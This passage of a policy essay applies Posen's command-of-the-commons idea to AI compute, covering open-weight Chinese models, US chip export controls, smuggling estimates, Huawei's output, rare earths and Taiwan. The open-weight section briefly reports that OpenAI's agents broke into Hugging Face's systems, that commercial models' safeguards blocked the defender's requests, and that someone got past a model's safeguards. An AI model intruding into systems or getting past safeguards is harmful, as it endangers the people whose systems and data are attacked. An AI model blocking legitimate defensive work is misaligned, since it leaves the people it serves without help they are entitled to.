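This is the closest thing in compute to Posen's "vastly more use", but it describes what the United States could do. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top AI labs. Google and Meta, for example, use a significant amount to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those chips would count as AI workers only if someone moved them to other work.

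### Downloadable models as a contested zone

Posen's contested zone is where cheap weapons let weaker opponents do real damage. Open-weight models might be the AI equivalent of those weapons, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of model downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and American developers for 31 percent. Many companies now use expensive American models for difficult work and Chinese ones for routine tasks, which can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 percent. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending partly by doing this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company first tried to use commercial models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it ran a Chinese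 model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on its own machines to contain the attack.

Downloadable Chinese models only partly resemble Posen's contested zone. An Iranian mine can stop an American ship from using a strait, whereas a Chinese model takes customers from American companies without stopping them from using their data centres. It also takes away some of Washington's power to deny AI to others. China may earn little from the sales that American companies lose. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

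There is also a good argument that free models do not cancel out a lead in compute, because running them still takes compute. A small model can answer simple questions on a local machine, but long tasks that use many AI agents together need a large data centre. Chinese providers already struggle to meet demand at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a user who had a copy would need powerful hardware to run it.

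The trouble with this reply is that the hardware may be American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also helps Chinese models spread. American cloud companies host open-weight models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and earn money whichever the customer picks. The United States could therefore keep its lead in compute and still lose influence over which models people run. The hardware requirement is also becoming easier to meet. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

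### Companies own the machines

Companies own most AI compute, and their share is growing. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, industry's share of the world total rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Epoch AI found that the five largest American owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has about a quarter, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

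Congress approved $30 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the American government's programme to give researchers access to compute. CNAS calculates that the biggest companies are investing about $23,000 for each of those dollars.

The companies that build the best models often do not own their machines either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. This spreads the national lead across rival firms. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If China pooled its compute and the American companies did not, this gap would shrink further.

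The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how private ownership can limit the state's use of AI. Anthropic tried to set limits on the use of its model, whereas shipyards do not tell the Navy which missions its submarines may carry out. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label could push Anthropic out of military work, but it could not by itself make the company supply the model on the military's terms.

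The government had less trouble stopping Anthropic from serving its customers. Days after the release of Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, someone found a way around the safeguards. Export controls then forced the company to suspend the model for every user, as Goujon and colleagues recount. Washington can evidently shut off an American model more easily than it can direct how the model's developer serves the state.

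## What happened when the United States tried to deny compute to rivals

Washington has had less success in cutting China off from chips. It has tried since October 2022, and has changed how strict its restrictions are several times. As a result, China has less compute than it wants, but still enough to train models that trail American ones by months.

### Four years of changing rules

At first the United States restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all AI chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed under the limits. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Chinese customers got 790,000 of them before the department tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth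 of H20s by April 2025, when the Trump administration required a licence for them too.

That restriction lasted three months, until Washington lifted it in July 2025. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, and an American laboratory had to test the chips, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing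 Commodities* explains. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Policy on data centres outside China also changed direction. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. This created an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips for their operations abroad. BIS (2026) closed it a year later with guidance that such sales had needed a licence all along. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips had been shipped by then, and the guidance did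 not require data centres to stop using them.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to rented compute. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a Chinese customer can still rent roughly 760 of them in one data centre without the supplier needing a licence. Operators who already serve larger Chinese customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these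 countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Congress may now make the policy harder to reverse. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills in the annual defence bill, the last of the leaders involved to do so. The AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor their inventories.

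The strictest form of tracking would have each chip signal its own location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could do it.

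### Why Washington needs other governments

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of them. The United States therefore uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The version for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world. The November rule also covers American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

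Chip factories have to check their customers too. If a designer without American approval orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume that it is a restricted AI chip until evidence shows otherwise. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 shows why Washington worries about this. Analysts who took it apart found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, Epoch AI reports.

The United States can enforce its legal claims more easily when the governments concerned agree with them. American and allied firms control about 90 percent of chipmaking equipment, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called this a political success and credited persistent diplomacy and goodwill from earlier cooperation against Russia. But neither country matched every American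 restriction. Neither, for example, barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

The MATCH Act would give partners 150 days to match American export controls. In negotiations, its sponsors have already replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix also depend on American permission, now needing annual licences for shipments of chipmaking tools, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a technology company's blog.

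### How much compute still reaches China

Through 2025, the United States mostly slowed China's purchases of AI chips rather than stopping them. Much of China's compute came from American companies with Washington's permission. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including about 2.7 million that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million that were Chinese-made.

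CSIS left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from legitimate supply chains, adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases, and got about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their deals, and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the compute inside China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

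Known cases account for almost 300,000 of these, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the cases. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

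Trade statistics support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Stricter rules also make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the three months of the H20 ban.

Renting compute from foreign clouds was simpler than smuggling chips and was usually legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk found that most of the compute available to China came from Chinese companies and foreign clouds.

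Chinese-made chips are still a weak substitute. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are much faster. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, which makes Huawei's less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. A report that TrendForce summarized reached a similar figure and expected it to fall to 2 percent in 2027, even on highly optimistic assumptions about production.

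Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 in how much data it can move to and from memory per dollar, which matters a great deal when a model is writing its answers.

The tightest limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The H200 decision was large by comparison, because a million H200s would have given China more computing power than Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

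### Whether denial works

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, makes a strong case that US export controls on chips work. He argues that they block China from learning the most advanced techniques from foreign companies, as it once did in telecoms and cars. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs for lack of chips. Camba also defends selling China weaker chips, because they keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware and software, and the revenue helps American companies develop the next generation.

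Later events have weakened this last part of the argument. It requires China to keep buying, but Huang has since confirmed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Camba also dismissed smuggling as too small to matter, relying on a CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, or 6 to 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that smuggling roughly tripled in 2025.

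CSIS is more cautious. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's total, but argued that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It expected the controls to matter later, when a single model might need millions of chips and a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic ones would no longer be enough. The growth of the largest data centres supports that expectation. Huawei's site at Horinger comes close to the 100,000 chips in CSIS's example, but it now has only a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American site.

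Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail. Smuggling weakens them, and developers can increasingly improve models without more hardware, as DeepSeek did with better memory management and synthetic data. DeepSeek is an imperfect example, though, because its founder blames a shortage of compute for the company's gap with its American rivals. Chatham House also argues that success increasingly depends on how quickly a country puts AI to use, for which smaller models are often enough. It recommends adding controls on who can use advanced models and on cloud customers.

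The two sides disagree more about what the chips are for than about how many China has. The controls have failed if the aim is to keep China from building good models, because Chinese models are only months behind. They have done much better at limiting how many copies of a model China can run, or how many experiments its researchers can try. The main factual question between CSIS and Chatham House is whether the best models will keep needing more chips even as algorithms become more efficient.

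### Disabled, or pushed to build

Posen's third test requires that the loser be unable to try again for a very long time, so a shortage alone does not meet it. Export controls leave China with its existing chips, its engineers and the money it would have spent on Nvidia's products.

Much of that money now goes to Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Chinese government pushes data centres to use domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Beijing's limits on the H20 also kept Nvidia from recovering sales that Washington had allowed.

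China has also reorganized itself for a long contest. In 2023 the Communist Party created a commission for science and technology, now under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also leads the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole supply chain. Chip design software may be the hardest part to replace, because Huawei would have to start almost from scratch.

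China might have built much of its own chip industry even if the United States had kept selling it chips. Camba points out that Huawei learned from American telecoms firms while they were free to operate in China, and later displaced them.

China has not yet closed the gap with Nvidia. Huawei's production has nearly doubled in a year, but Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that Epoch AI expects Huawei's to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The memory shortage should ease by 2028, and the weakness of the chips themselves will then matter more. They are weak largely because China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. CSIS reported that Huawei hoped to begin volume production with a Chinese alternative by 2027, but Epoch AI thinks China probably won't succeed until after 2030.

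China is therefore in a better position than the defeated navy in Posen's account, because it never had to stop making chips. The United States has to renew its lead with each generation of chips, which requires Nvidia and TSMC to keep improving and the Netherlands to keep withholding its chipmaking machines from China.

### China's answer with rare earths

China can also deny its rivals materials they need. It has roughly 70 percent of the world's refining capacity for 20 strategic minerals and is the largest refiner of 19 of them. On 29 September 2025, the Trump administration extended its export restrictions to the foreign affiliates of restricted companies. Ten days later, China required licences for exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. The two governments then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both measures for a year, though the United States kept its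 main controls on chips.

Camba thinks China can use its hold on rare earths against other countries only once, because high prices lead those countries to open their own mines and refineries. After China and Japan had a dispute in 2010, rare-earth prices rose perhaps tenfold and Japan found other suppliers. New projects in Australia, Canada and Norway could weaken China's hold considerably by the early 2030s.

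That may be right about the long run, but Washington had to decide within weeks. American stockpiles can sustain only some defence production, and only for several months. Posen's definition of command assumes the leader can defeat anyone who tries to shut it out. In this contest, however, each side could seriously damage the other, and the United States agreed to a truce.

### Factories within range of Chinese missiles

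American control of compute also depends on the sea and air around Taiwan. Nvidia's current and planned AI chips all come from TSMC, and nearly all of them pass through Taiwan. Biddle and Oelrich concluded that China could stop the island's merchant shipping. If it did, the United States would have hardly any new chips to license for export.

If shipments from Taiwan stopped, China would also lose access to TSMC's products, but export controls already block most of them. China's own factories could keep working. At 2026 rates, Nvidia's customers would lose most of their 23 million H100-equivalents a year, while Huawei might still make several hundred thousand.

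The United States would not lose its lead at once. It had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while China had access to 2.8 million. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need almost 14 years to make up the difference. China would probably catch up sooner, since Huawei's output is growing and American chips would wear out, but the installed chips would still give the United States several years to build factories elsewhere.

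The Taiwanese factories that give the United States its advantage in compute are in a contested zone, in Posen's sense. In Anderson and Press's model, the nearby American air bases are in that zone too. American dominance of compute therefore depends on military command of the commons. The United States could lose control of the chip supply in a naval war even if its export policy worked.

### How allies and middle powers respond

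Posen warned that if the leading power became domineering, other governments would deny it bases. No ally in the chip supply chain has done anything as drastic. But the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid objections from industry and from other governments, including allies. The Netherlands and Japan cooperated on restricting chipmaking equipment but kept some decisions for themselves.

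Countries that buy chips have less to bargain with. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries in the November rule now need American licences, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule gives Washington more control over compute in those countries, but also gives their governments a reason to want suppliers that Washington does not control.

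Chatham House argues that the unpredictability of American policy is already having this effect. It links the growth of sovereign AI projects to the risk of relying on systems that depend on Washington's goodwill, and recommends that like-minded states spread their digital infrastructure among themselves. China's use of rare earths as leverage has had the opposite effect, bringing Australia and the G7 countries, including the United States and Japan, closer together on minerals, with shared stockpiles and financing.

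Allies may first respond to American pressure by enforcing export controls weakly. A government can accept the controls and then check few shipments, and years may pass before anyone compares the trade figures, whereas it can't deny the United States an airbase without openly refusing. The MATCH Act would raise the pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, the two most important allies for chipmaking equipment, by giving them five months to adopt restrictions that they have so far chosen not to match.
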